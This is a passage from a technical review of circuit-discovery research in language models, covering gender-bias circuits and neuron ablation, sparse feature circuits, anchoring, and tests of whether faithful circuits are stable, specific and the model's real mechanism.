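These results support the claim that the circuits share components, but the choice of counterfactuals may have exaggerated the overlap. The counterfactuals replace a stereotypically female subject such as "nurse" with "male", and a stereotypically male one with "woman", so the comparison contrasts a stereotype with a factual gender.

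This design goes back to *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which replaced "nurse" with "man" to get the largest possible change in the pronoun. In its worked example, the model gives "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1% after "The nurse said that", compared with 2.4% and 31.5% after "The man said that". The logit difference moves from 2.0 in favour of "she" to 2.6 in favour of "he". If equal probabilities count as neutral, more than half of this shift comes from the meaning of "man" rather than from the stereotype about nurses.

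Edges that carry the factual gender of "male" can therefore score highly even in the search for a stereotype circuit, so the search itself creates some overlap with the factual circuits. Replacing "nurse" with a stereotypically male occupation, such as "pilot", would avoid this problem.

### Ablating the neurons behind stereotyped answers

The second part of *GKnow* ranks MLP neurons without using counterfactuals. Veloso and Schütze raised each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and added up the effects on the probability of the expected answer. They ranked the neurons on prompts that ask for the gender of a stereotyped subject, then set the highest-ranked ones to zero and tested the model on new prompts.

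The table shows the result of ablating 50 neurons in Llama, about 0.01% of its MLP neurons. The probabilities add up to 100%, so they are evidently shares among the three listed answers. The neutral answer is "they" or "person".

| Answer | Stereotyped prompts, before | After | Factual prompts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gender | 67.7% | 47.0% | 91.5% | 79.9% |
| Opposite gender | 28.9% | 23.8% | 7.2% | 12.4% |
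| Neutral | 3.4% | 29.2% | 1.3% | 7.8% |

On stereotyped prompts, the expected answer is the stereotype, so a method for removing bias should weaken the model's preference for it, as the ablation did. On factual prompts, the expected answer is correct. The model preferred that answer on every factual prompt before the ablation, but afterwards it preferred the opposite gender on about 5% of them and the neutral answer on another 5%.

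A bias benchmark with only stereotyped prompts would produce just the first half of the table, and the ablation would look like a success. Its scores couldn't be used to tell whether a model has lost its stereotypes or has partly lost the meaning of "sister". A model that answered every question with "they" or "person" would score even better.

The stereotyped half of the table is also less encouraging than it looks, because nearly all the probability that the stereotyped answer loses goes to the neutral one, and the opposite gender loses some too. The stereotyped gender was 2.3 times as likely as the opposite one before the ablation and is still 2.0 times as likely after it. On factual prompts, the corresponding ratio falls by about half, from 12.8 to 6.5. Going by these averages, when the model does choose a gender, the ablation weakens its preference for the factual answer more than its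 preference for the stereotyped one.

The side effects depend on how many neurons one ablates and on what replaces their activations. Veloso and Schütze also tried mean ablation. These are the shares of the expected answer before and after:

| Model | Ablation | Neurons | Stereotyped prompts | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Zero | 10 | 67.7% → 63.6% | 91.5% → 90.1% |
| Llama | Zero | 50 | 67.7% → 47.0% | 91.5% → 79.9% |
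| Llama | Mean | 50 | 67.7% → 61.5% | 91.5% → 88.2% |
| Olmo | Mean | 10 | 63.7% → 58.6% | 90.1% → 86.8% |
| Olmo | Mean | 50 | 63.7% → 49.8% | 90.1% → 57.5% |

Zeroing ten neurons in Llama lowers the stereotyped answer by three times as many points as the factual one, but zeroing 50 lowers it by less than twice as many. This suggests that the highest-ranked neurons are somewhat more specific to stereotypes than those further down. In Olmo, mean-ablating 50 neurons damages the factual answers more than twice as much as the stereotyped ones. Veloso and Schütze conclude that ablation is an unreliable way to remove gender bias. Their results justify this for whole neurons, but don't show that the factual and stereotyped signals are inseparable.

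The benefit didn't clearly carry over to another benchmark either. Zeroing the 50 neurons in Llama lowered the stereotyped answer's share from 65.3% to 62.6% on 104 gender items from StereoSet, a widely used and much criticised test of stereotypes. The drop wasn't statistically significant.

### Could generic components explain the overlap?

To test whether ablating any neurons would do similar damage, Veloso and Schütze zeroed 50 random neurons in Llama. No answer's share changed by more than 0.02 percentage points, so the damage depends on which neurons are zeroed. They also zeroed 50 neurons that ranked highly only on the stereotyped prompts. The stereotyped answer's share rose from 67.7% to 68.0%, and the model's preferred answers didn't change. Most of the effect on stereotypes must therefore come from neurons that also matter on factual prompts.

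But these shared neurons may not encode gender. The neuron ranking measures only the probability of the expected answer, so a neuron that raises the probabilities of "she" and "he" equally would score well. The counterfactual in the circuit search largely rules out such neurons.

Some of the shared neurons seem to be generic in this way. Veloso and Schütze multiplied each neuron's output by the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits to see which tokens it promotes or suppresses. One Olmo neuron promotes "her" and "she" and suppresses "he" and "his". It ranks highly on both stereotyped and factual prompts, so it is a good candidate for a mixed role. Another promotes "him", "them" and "her" and suppresses "he" and "she", so it appears to deal with grammatical case. A third promotes "they", "he" and "she" together.

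Generic components probably explain part of the overlap between neurons, and the words Olmo produces after ablation also support this. For pronoun prompts with stereotyped subjects, zeroing the five highest-ranked neurons reduced the number of personal pronouns among the model's top ten tokens from 308 to 130, while the number of base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344. The model had lost some of its tendency to produce a pronoun at all. But generic components can't easily explain why the correct gender became so much less likely relative to the wrong one on factual prompts, since a neuron that promotes both equally has no effect on their ratio.

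*Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for removing generic parts from a circuit. It argues that circuits found on real text also contain paths for other skills the text happens to require, such as arithmetic in a passage meant to test copying. For each text sample, the method finds three circuits in GPT-2 small, one for the original text, one for a version that keeps the background but not the target skill, and one for the last token alone. It keeps the paths that often occur in the original's circuit but in neither of the other two.

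On the task of copying the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, removing the resulting 466 paths changed the output on almost every sample, whereas removing 500 random paths had much less effect. The circuits also contained many paths that belonged to the background or to the last token. The same subtraction could help with *GKnow*, by finding a circuit for sentences that require a pronoun but don't indicate gender, removing its paths from both gender circuits, and measuring the overlap of the remaining paths.

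### Earlier searches for bias

Vig and colleagues were the first to trace gender bias through GPT-2 by swapping activations. They separated the direct effect of changing "nurse" to "man" from the indirect effect through a single neuron or head, which they measured by resample ablation. Much of the effect passed through relatively few components. Changing some of these together had a larger effect than the sum of their individual effects.

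Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, compared three methods of finding the heads responsible for gender bias among the 144 in GPT-2 small. Five of the ten highest-ranked heads were the same for all three methods. The heads were mostly in the last layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found them in the middle layers. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the datasets caused the difference, since Vig and colleagues relied mainly on pronoun-resolution tests such as WinoBias, while they themselves used sentences like "The nurse said that".

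They then fine-tuned only the selected heads on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. This improved the score on CrowS-Pairs, which compares more and less stereotyped sentences, by 3.5% to 4.8%. On WinoBias, the improvement was 0.9% to 1.4%, less than the 1.9% from training ten random heads.

The training also made the model about 17% worse at predicting ordinary text and 2% to 3% worse on BLiMP, a test of grammar. Training the random heads did just as much damage, so these losses don't show that the bias heads serve other functions. The model did not get worse at matching words such as "herself" to the gender of a noun, which is a form of factual gender. Retraining heads instead of switching them off can therefore separate the bias from the facts, at least to some extent.

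### Bias edges and other language tasks

*Dissecting Bias in LLMs* (Chandna, Bashir and Sen, 2025) provides a wider check for side effects. It uses EAP to find the edges behind two biases in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large and Llama-2. One concerns nationality, as in negative continuations of "Afghan people are so", and the other concerns gender and occupations. The counterfactuals replace the nationality with "Emirati" and the occupation with "broadcaster", the terms for which the models showed the least bias. This avoids bringing factual gender into the comparison.

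The edges for nationality and gender hardly overlapped, but this is weak evidence that the models have no common circuit for bias, because a small change in wording, from "Afghan people are so" to "As expected, Afghan people are so", also replaced almost all the nationality edges. The gender edges were more stable across wordings. Further training altered the important edges for nationality bias, even when the training text was Shakespeare, which was unrelated to the test.

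To reduce bias, Chandna and colleagues replaced the activations on the top edges with those from the counterfactual. They made the same replacements while the models judged whether sentences were grammatical (CoLA) and identified the names of people and places (CoNLL-2003). The table shows five of their twelve results.

| Model and bias | Bias | CoLA | CoNLL-2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, nationality | −35.9% | −22.6% | −20.4% |
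| GPT-2 small, gender | −21.9% | −0.7% | −2.7% |
| GPT-2 large, gender | −1.2% | −10.0% | −1.2% |
| Llama-2, nationality | −35.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2, gender | −28.8% | −5.7% | −6.3% |

Chandna and colleagues conclude that bias edges overlap with those for other language tasks. The first row fits this well, but the fourth shows a large reduction in bias with no drop in performance on either test. The damage also needs to be compared with the damage from corrupting other edges. Nationality bias in GPT-2 small involved 400 edges, or 1.2% of the model's edges, and corrupting any 400 influential edges might make the model worse at judging grammar.

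A general language test can also miss the most important damage. In *GKnow*, the facts most at risk were those closest to the bias, such as the gender of "sister". The corresponding check for nationality, which neither CoLA nor CoNLL-2003 includes, would be whether Llama-2 can still identify where Afghan people come from.

### A bias that isn't social

Anchoring is the tendency of people and language models to shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, looked for the circuits behind it in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and their instruction-tuned versions. They turned 100 questions with numerical answers into multiple-choice questions with nine options. Before the question, a sentence about a slot machine mentions either a low or a high anchor, such as 15 or 49 when the right answer is 27 days. The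 control prompt replaces the anchor with a string of X's of the same token length.

The metric is the logit of the correct option minus that of the anchor option. The anchor lowered this difference on average in all four models, by only 0.12 for low anchors in the original Llama but by 7.1 for high anchors in the instruction-tuned Qwen. To test a circuit, Owusu and colleagues ran the control prompt and replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from the anchored prompt. A circuit scores 1 if it fully prevents the anchor from affecting the answer.

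They summarised the scores with CPR but capped faithfulness at 1, so overshoot couldn't raise the result. EAP-IG's edge circuits scored between 0.915 and 0.971, and its node circuits between 0.60 and 0.71. An edge circuit can include one of a head's outgoing connections and leave out another, so the gap could arise if a head sends the anchor's influence to one later component and useful information to another. But node circuits also score worse on MIB's ordinary tasks, so the gap isn't specific to bias.

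Circuits that share about two thirds of their edges can transfer almost completely or very little. Circuits for low and high anchors shared 66% to 71% of their edges when each contained 5% of the model's edges, and circuits for the original and instruction-tuned models shared 64% to 66%. The low and high circuits worked nearly as well on each other's prompts as on their own, with a CPR of at least 0.933, while random edges did much worse. But when Owusu and colleagues ran the original Qwen on low-anchor prompts with the edges found in its instruction-tuned version, faithfulness at 5% of the edges dropped from 0.917 to 0.291. Transfer between the two versions was often much better for high anchors.

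The experiment does not show whether the components that work out the answer also carry the anchor's influence. Low and high anchors are two forms of the same bias, and the question is the same in the anchored and control prompts, so the search mostly misses components that only work out the answer. Testing for overlap would require finding a second circuit, by changing the question instead of the anchor, and comparing it with the first.

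### Separating the signals with sparse features

The units in *GKnow* are edges and neurons, either of which can carry several signals at once. A sparse autoencoder splits a component's output into smaller parts. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write an activation **x** as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x}),$$

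where each **v**<sub>i</sub> is a fixed direction, or feature, and *f<sub>i</sub>* is how strongly it is active. The constant **b** is the same for every input, and the error **ε** is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Setting one *f<sub>i</sub>* to zero removes that feature and leaves the rest of the activation intact, as in model A at the start of this section.

In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 of these nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on subject–verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. As they point out, the comparison isn't quite fair, because some of the nodes were error terms, each of which is a whole vector.

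They then tested whether features can separate gender from profession. They trained a classifier on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using training data in which every professor was male and every nurse female. A classifier can't learn from such data which of the two signals it should use. Their method, SHIFT, finds the classifier's circuit of features, has a person mark the features that seem irrelevant to the profession, and sets those to zero. It needs no biographies of male nurses or female professors. An optional last step retrains the classifier with the marked features still set to zero.

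The table shows accuracy on a balanced set. The gender column gives the share of predictions that match the person's gender, and 50% means that gender no longer helps predict the output. The worst group is the one of the four combinations of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
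| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Best neurons to ablate | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT does about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. Ablating neurons works much less well, even though Marks and colleagues chose them using balanced data. So many neurons in this model seem to mix gender with information about the profession, while features separate the two well enough to remove gender and keep the information about the profession.

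*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) later repeated the test, selecting features by training a sparse linear classifier on them. The method's accuracy on professions was similar to or slightly better than SHIFT's, and the gender score stayed near 50%. It also needed fewer features and much less computing time, particularly for large models. The separation therefore doesn't depend on one way of choosing the features.

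Inspecting only an autoencoder's features would miss any gender signal in its errors, so the result depends on the autoencoder. In the original work, the errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) rebuilt the profession classifier's circuit with a general autoencoder and with one trained further on specialised data. Both circuits still contained error terms that affected the output.

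SHIFT does not contradict *GKnow* either, because the two deal with different signals. The profession classifier doesn't need gender information, so removing all of it does no harm. A model continuing "The sister is nice, isn't" needs factual gender and should lose only the stereotypes. If "nurse" and "sister" activate the same feminine feature, ablating it would damage both answers, just as ablating the neurons did. One could test this directly by looking for earlier features that respond to "nurse" but not to "sister", ablating them, and checking whether the model still predicts "she" after "sister".

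## Whether a faithful circuit is the model's own mechanism

Editing a circuit to remove a bias makes sense only if the circuit is what the model really uses. Researchers often treat a high faithfulness score as evidence of this, but the score compares only outputs. Getting from the score to the mechanism takes an argument with four premises:

1. The circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on the test prompts.
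2. Ablating the rest of the model creates no behaviour of its own.
3. No quite different circuit passes the same test.
4. The test prompts represent the task.

If all four are true, the best explanation of the score is that the model uses this circuit to do the task. Any one of them can be false while the others are true.

### Whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour

Faithfulness scores are direct evidence on this point, although they depend on the ablation, the metric, the averaging and which edges the test keeps. Makou and colleagues distinguish two tests of the same circuit. An edge-level test keeps only the edges that the search selected. A source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any node where a selected edge starts. If the search selects one edge from an early MLP with 500 outgoing edges, the source-level test keeps all 500.

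On Makou and colleagues' copying task, the source-level test raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit that seems to get 90% of the prompts right could therefore get as few as 5% right with only its own edges. According to Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies test at the level of whole components or source nodes, so the scores they report are for larger circuits than the ones they describe. Makou and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which the IOI circuit failed systematically on some types of harmless input.

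### Whether ablation creates the behaviour

A circuit could also reproduce the behaviour by a route that exists only because the rest of the model is switched off. This risk is greatest when a search optimises the circuit directly for a good score, as in work on weight-sparse models.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models that OpenAI researchers trained on Python code while keeping most of the weights at zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron has few connections, which should make circuits easier to read. The circuits' nodes are also much smaller than usual, for example single neurons or channels of an attention head.

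For each of 20 simple coding tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. They used mask learning, with mean ablation for the nodes outside the circuit. The circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. The circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects the opening mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

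One of these circuits also predicted mistakes in the unpruned model. To decide how many brackets to close, the circuit averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. If the unpruned model does the same, a very long list should dilute the signal, and unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should inflate it. Both kinds of input made the unpruned model close lists wrongly, and long lists caused errors in ordinary models too. This is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score because it comes from a model with nothing ablated.

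A later replication on models trained on simple stories, however, found that this kind of search can return small, readable circuits that misrepresent the model. About ten nodes were enough to continue a phrase such as "when Rita fell asleep," with the right choice of "she" or "he". When the right answers were replaced with nonsense ("is" after a male name and "when" after a female one), a circuit of about 30 nodes produced the nonsense words with a loss below 0.05, or a typical probability of over 95%.

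There is no reason for the model to contain a mechanism for this, so the search must have assembled one from parts with other functions. It could do so because there are more than 10<sup>87</sup> ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000. The nonsense circuit was three times as large as the real one, so size helps somewhat in telling them apart, but 30 nodes would hardly look suspicious without that comparison.

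Circuits for sensible tasks also differed from the model. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit for the pronoun task included none of the nodes that compute this attention, so the head attended equally to every token. The head still passed on the name's gender, because the circuit's value nodes were active almost only on names. On a prompt with eight tokens, a head that attends equally to every token passes on an eighth of the name's signal.

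A weak signal can be enough because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard length before computing the logits. Suppose the full model writes 10 units in the direction of the right answer and the whole vector has a length of 50, so the right answer's share is 0.2. If a circuit writes only 1 unit but its whole vector has a length of 2, the share is 0.5, and the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does. When the replication fixed the rescaling at the full model's values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

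Individual nodes can also mean something different in the circuit than in the full model. In a circuit that predicts whether a sentence ends in a question mark, one node was active on questions and close to zero elsewhere. In the full model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence didn't indicate whether the sentence was a question.

The clearest mismatch appeared on new prompts. In a simplified version of IOI, the right pronoun refers to the first of two people. The search used only prompts where the two had different genders, so choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender worked just as well. Of 100 searches with different random starting points, 77 reached the required loss. When both people had the same gender, many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero, whereas the full model gave it 81% on average. The shortcut therefore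 can't be the full model's main method, though the model may contain a weak version of it, because it did slightly better (89%) on prompts with different genders.

These results are evidence against the search method rather than weight-sparse training. They may also exaggerate the problem for OpenAI's circuits, because the replication mostly used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits. According to its conclusion, mean ablation might have been more faithful but would require about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. Fixing the rescaling made circuits generalise better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one, so it isn't a complete remedy either.

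*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* similarly states that its circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. Values inside the circuit that supposedly mean the same thing were interchangeable only for some tasks. Early results also suggested that circuits performed much worse when the nodes outside them took varying values from ordinary text instead of their means. The search's last step rescales and shifts the circuit's logits to improve the loss, and the OpenAI researchers say it is unclear whether this is justified.

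They nevertheless consider mean ablation unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, since unusual internal states should harm performance much more often than they help. This argument is good for a circuit chosen in advance but weaker for one found by search, because a search can select the rare cases where the unusual state helps. The OpenAI researchers ran up to 256 searches for each model and task to tune the settings, which gives such cases more chances to appear.

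One suggestion in the discussion of the replication was to ablate randomly or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, instead of all of them. A circuit that relies on a particular combination of ablations would then fail. The adversary needs limits, such as using the same subset for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise.

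### Whether a different circuit would pass

An attribution score is an average over a sample of prompts, and a new sample gives a slightly different average. The difference can determine whether an edge near the cut-off enters the circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) therefore treat a circuit as a statistical estimate and ask how much it varies.

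They first measured how much an edge's score varies between prompts in GPT-2 small. With exact patching, the standard deviation was often about half the mean, and with EAP it often exceeded the mean. Averaging removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 3% of the mean. An error of that size hardly matters for the strongest edges, but many edges near the cut-off may have scores that differ by less than the error.

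Méloux and colleagues then repeated the full search with EAP-IG for IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In the bootstrap condition, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement. The table shows averages over models and tasks. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different outputs.

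| Change between searches | Jaccard similarity | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.56 | 44% |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with a similarity of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges. Paraphrasing changed the circuits least, although Wu and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues for the claim that paraphrases can change circuits dramatically. The rows aren't fully comparable because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement.

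The errors in the table limit what we can conclude from these numbers about uniqueness. The premise is that no quite different circuit passes the test, and circuits that disagree with the model on 44% of prompts don't pass it themselves. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the IOI circuits from seven variants of the method had only 3 to 12 edges and errors of 69% or more. Five of the seven had an error of exactly 69%, which suggests that they did little more than an empty circuit would.

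The Greater-Than circuits in the same model are a better test, with errors of about 20% for six of the seven variants. Two of these circuits had 10 and 28 edges, and their Jaccard similarity of 0.086 implies that they shared only three. Very different circuits can therefore have nearly equal errors, at least when they agree only modestly with the model.

Circuits found by two scoring methods for the same task can overlap less than circuits found by one method for two different tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different backward signal. When the nodes were whole heads and MLPs, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56.

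Some of the instability comes from the scoring and can be reduced. Wu and colleagues compared EAP-IG with their conductance-based method by running circuit searches on four samples of 1,000 prompts each. Circuits from the conductance method were at least as similar across samples as those from EAP-IG, and about as faithful. Méloux and colleagues stress that instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally valid, since noise in the estimates also causes instability. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard similarity is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples.

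Toy models provide stronger evidence against uniqueness because noise does not affect the results. In 2025, Méloux and others exhaustively searched small networks trained on Boolean functions. Makou and colleagues recount that the search revealed many circuits with zero error in the same network, and several consistent interpretations of each circuit. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

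### Circuits with different edges and the same function

In June 2026, Makou and colleagues responded to worries about unstable circuits by suggesting that differences between circuits may not matter if the circuits compute the same thing. Their main evidence is the copying experiment with rare and common words, which produced 75 circuits from four frequency bands and one mixed condition. Each prompt has five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to continue with the target.

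Makou and colleagues consistently found larger circuits with rare words, but they call the apparent difference in mechanism "phantom specialization". Edges that appeared only in one frequency band's circuits also helped on the other bands. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between prompts from different bands also gave no sign that the model represents them differently. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement had similar results.

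A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have found one, so they trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt and answering from memory. A cue determines which rule applies. In six of these models, direct ablation had confirmed that the rules rely on different components. The same analysis then found differences in both the edges and the function of the circuits.

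This is good evidence that a different set of edges needn't mean a different mechanism, but it doesn't identify which circuit the model uses. If the model contained twin circuits, as in the example of Wang and colleagues, either twin would pass the test on every band. Agreement in function can't show whether the intact model uses one twin and keeps the other as a backup, or uses both.

The experiment also varied the prompts very little, keeping their form and the rule for the answer the same, so the result doesn't carry over to new wordings or harder versions of a task. It also can't exclude small effects, because the test could reliably detect a circuit's advantage on its own band only if that advantage was at least 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model.

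Finally, the main circuits all come from one search method, ACDC. Makou and colleagues tried EAP-IG at the same circuit sizes, but in the larger models its circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC's. It is still unclear whether an equally good circuit from a different kind of search would share the same core of edges.

### Whether the prompts represent the task

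A circuit search averages over its prompts, so it returns one circuit even if the model handles some prompts differently from others. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrates this by mixing addition with entity binding, a task where the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in a given box. The table shows normalised faithfulness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for EAP-IG circuits with 5% of the edges.

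| Prompts used in the search | Addition | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task's prompts, so the model presumably handles the two tasks differently. Yet the circuit from the mixture is at least as faithful on each task as that task's own circuit. Of its edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Other pairs of tasks, models and scoring methods gave similar results, with 88% to 99% of the edges in at least one single-task circuit.

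The mixed circuit's scores do not show that it combines two mechanisms. The model may use every edge in the circuit, but it would be wrong to interpret those edges as a single algorithm.

The same can happen within one task. The researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter, and searched for a circuit on each variant. They tried each circuit on related variants of the same task. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on a variant than the circuit found on that variant, by more than sampling noise could explain.

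| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only about a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions, although most of the pairs are from entity binding. Failures could be large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for finding the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

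Transfer in only one direction doesn't necessarily mean separate mechanisms. In Llama, a circuit found mainly on sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but not the other way round. This would be expected if the longer sums need everything the shorter ones do and more. The seven pairs without any transfer are better evidence of different mechanisms within a task.

Edge overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard similarity was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one, and 0.45 for those that didn't transfer at all. Like the results of Makou and colleagues, this favours testing circuits on each other's prompts over comparing their edges.

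To find such differences without knowing the variants, the researchers grouped prompts by their individual attribution scores and searched for a circuit in each group. The grouping always separated different tasks, and it separated the two variants in all seven pairs that didn't transfer. In four of the seven, the circuits then clearly worked on different variants. For most other pairs, grouping showed no more structure than random splits, so the researchers treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

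Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic about tasks in general. They argue that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because nobody can list all possible templates. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, and the circuits formed two groups that followed the templates, with almost no overlap between the groups. Most of this evidence is about overlap, however, and circuits with little overlap can still do the same thing. They do report one case where patching a circuit from another prompt promoted singular verbs, although it was chosen to promote plural ones.

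Sparse training might solve this if it made the model reuse one circuit for every template. Wu and colleagues found that in OpenAI's weight-sparse models, circuits for different templates overlapped more as the weights became sparser. But the overlap between different tasks grew by a similar amount, so the models may just be using the same neurons for more functions.

They also propose defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. The prompts would then match the mechanism by definition, but a researcher who wants to know how a model resolves pronouns would still have to find out how many of these smaller tasks that involves.

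### Necessity and specificity

Even if a faithful circuit was found on representative prompts, the model might not need it for the task, or might need most of its parts for every task. Ablating the circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact tests for both possibilities. Necessity, or "kill", is how much this harms the circuit's own task. Specificity, or "net", is that harm minus the harm to other tasks. If the ablation lowers accuracy by 60 points on the circuit's own task and by 50 on other tasks, the kill is 60 and the net is 10.

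Ablating any large set of components does some damage. In May 2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* therefore measured necessity against a random set of the same size, with the same mix of heads and MLPs:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{random set ablated}) - \text{acc}(\text{circuit ablated})}{\text{acc}(\text{full model})}.$$

If accuracy is 90% in the full model, 70% without the random set and 30% without the circuit, necessity is (70 − 30)/90 = 0.44. To measure specificity, the study compares how much ablating a task's own circuit harms that task with how much ablating other tasks' circuits harms it on average. A task that almost any ablation would ruin therefore has a small specificity gap, even if ablating its own circuit doesn't harm other tasks and the circuit has a high net.

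The study covered six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. It ranked the nodes separately for each prompt, selected the top 10%, and built each task's circuit from the nodes selected for at least half the prompts. When the nodes were whole attention heads and MLPs ranked with EAP-IG, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the nodes selected for a single prompt. So circuits were consistent within a task, and for most tasks ablating the circuit did clearly more damage than ablating random sets of nodes.

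But the circuits weren't specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. With relevance patching, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits overlapped heavily, even between unrelated tasks, because they contained many of the same MLPs.

In some models, the choice of nodes makes overlap between circuits for different tasks almost inevitable. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLPs, so a circuit with 10% of these nodes has about 23. In the Gemma models, over 93% of the circuit's nodes were MLPs, so any two such circuits in Gemma 2 2B must share at least 18 of the 26 MLPs, whatever the tasks are. An analysis of Llama-3.2-3B found that the few attention heads shared by all tasks also had general roles.

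Single MLP neurons gave the opposite result. Ablating a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than ablating another task's neurons, but the task's circuit covered a median of only 3.9% of the neurons selected for a single prompt. The study concludes that whole components are too coarse to isolate what is specific to a task, while single neurons are too fine to describe the task in general. In preliminary tests, learned features didn't achieve both specificity and generality either.

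A circuit can be correct without being specific to one task. If the model needs its early MLPs to read any text, they are part of how it does IOI. But a list of such components explains little about IOI. The study tested only nodes, so the edges between shared components could still be more specific, for example if an MLP sends different information to different heads.

Necessity can also mislead, because self-repair may make a real mechanism seem unnecessary, and a misleading circuit may seem necessary. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that deleting a circuit's few nodes severely damages the full model on the task. This shows that the nodes matter, but not that they do the same job in the full model as in the circuit, and the replication found that the two jobs can differ.

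### Formal hypothesis tests

By 2024, researchers had begun to turn such checks into formal hypothesis tests. Méloux and colleagues credit Shi and colleagues with tests of faithfulness from that year. Such a test generally starts from a null hypothesis, for example that the circuit does no better than random circuits of the same size. If only 4 of 999 random circuits score at least as high as the circuit, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005, and researchers can reject the hypothesis. Makou and colleagues cite Shi and colleagues and another 2024 study for the finding that many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

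Méloux and colleagues point out that the tests apply to a fixed circuit. Those tests don't show whether a search on new prompts would find the same circuit. Repeating the search on bootstrap samples and testing every resulting circuit would check both how much the circuits vary and whether each one passes.

Random circuits are also a weak baseline for a circuit optimised by search. The 30-node circuit for the nonsense task would almost certainly beat 30 random nodes. It would be fairer to run the same search on several nonsense versions of the task and check whether the real task needs a much smaller circuit to reach the same loss, as it did in the replication.
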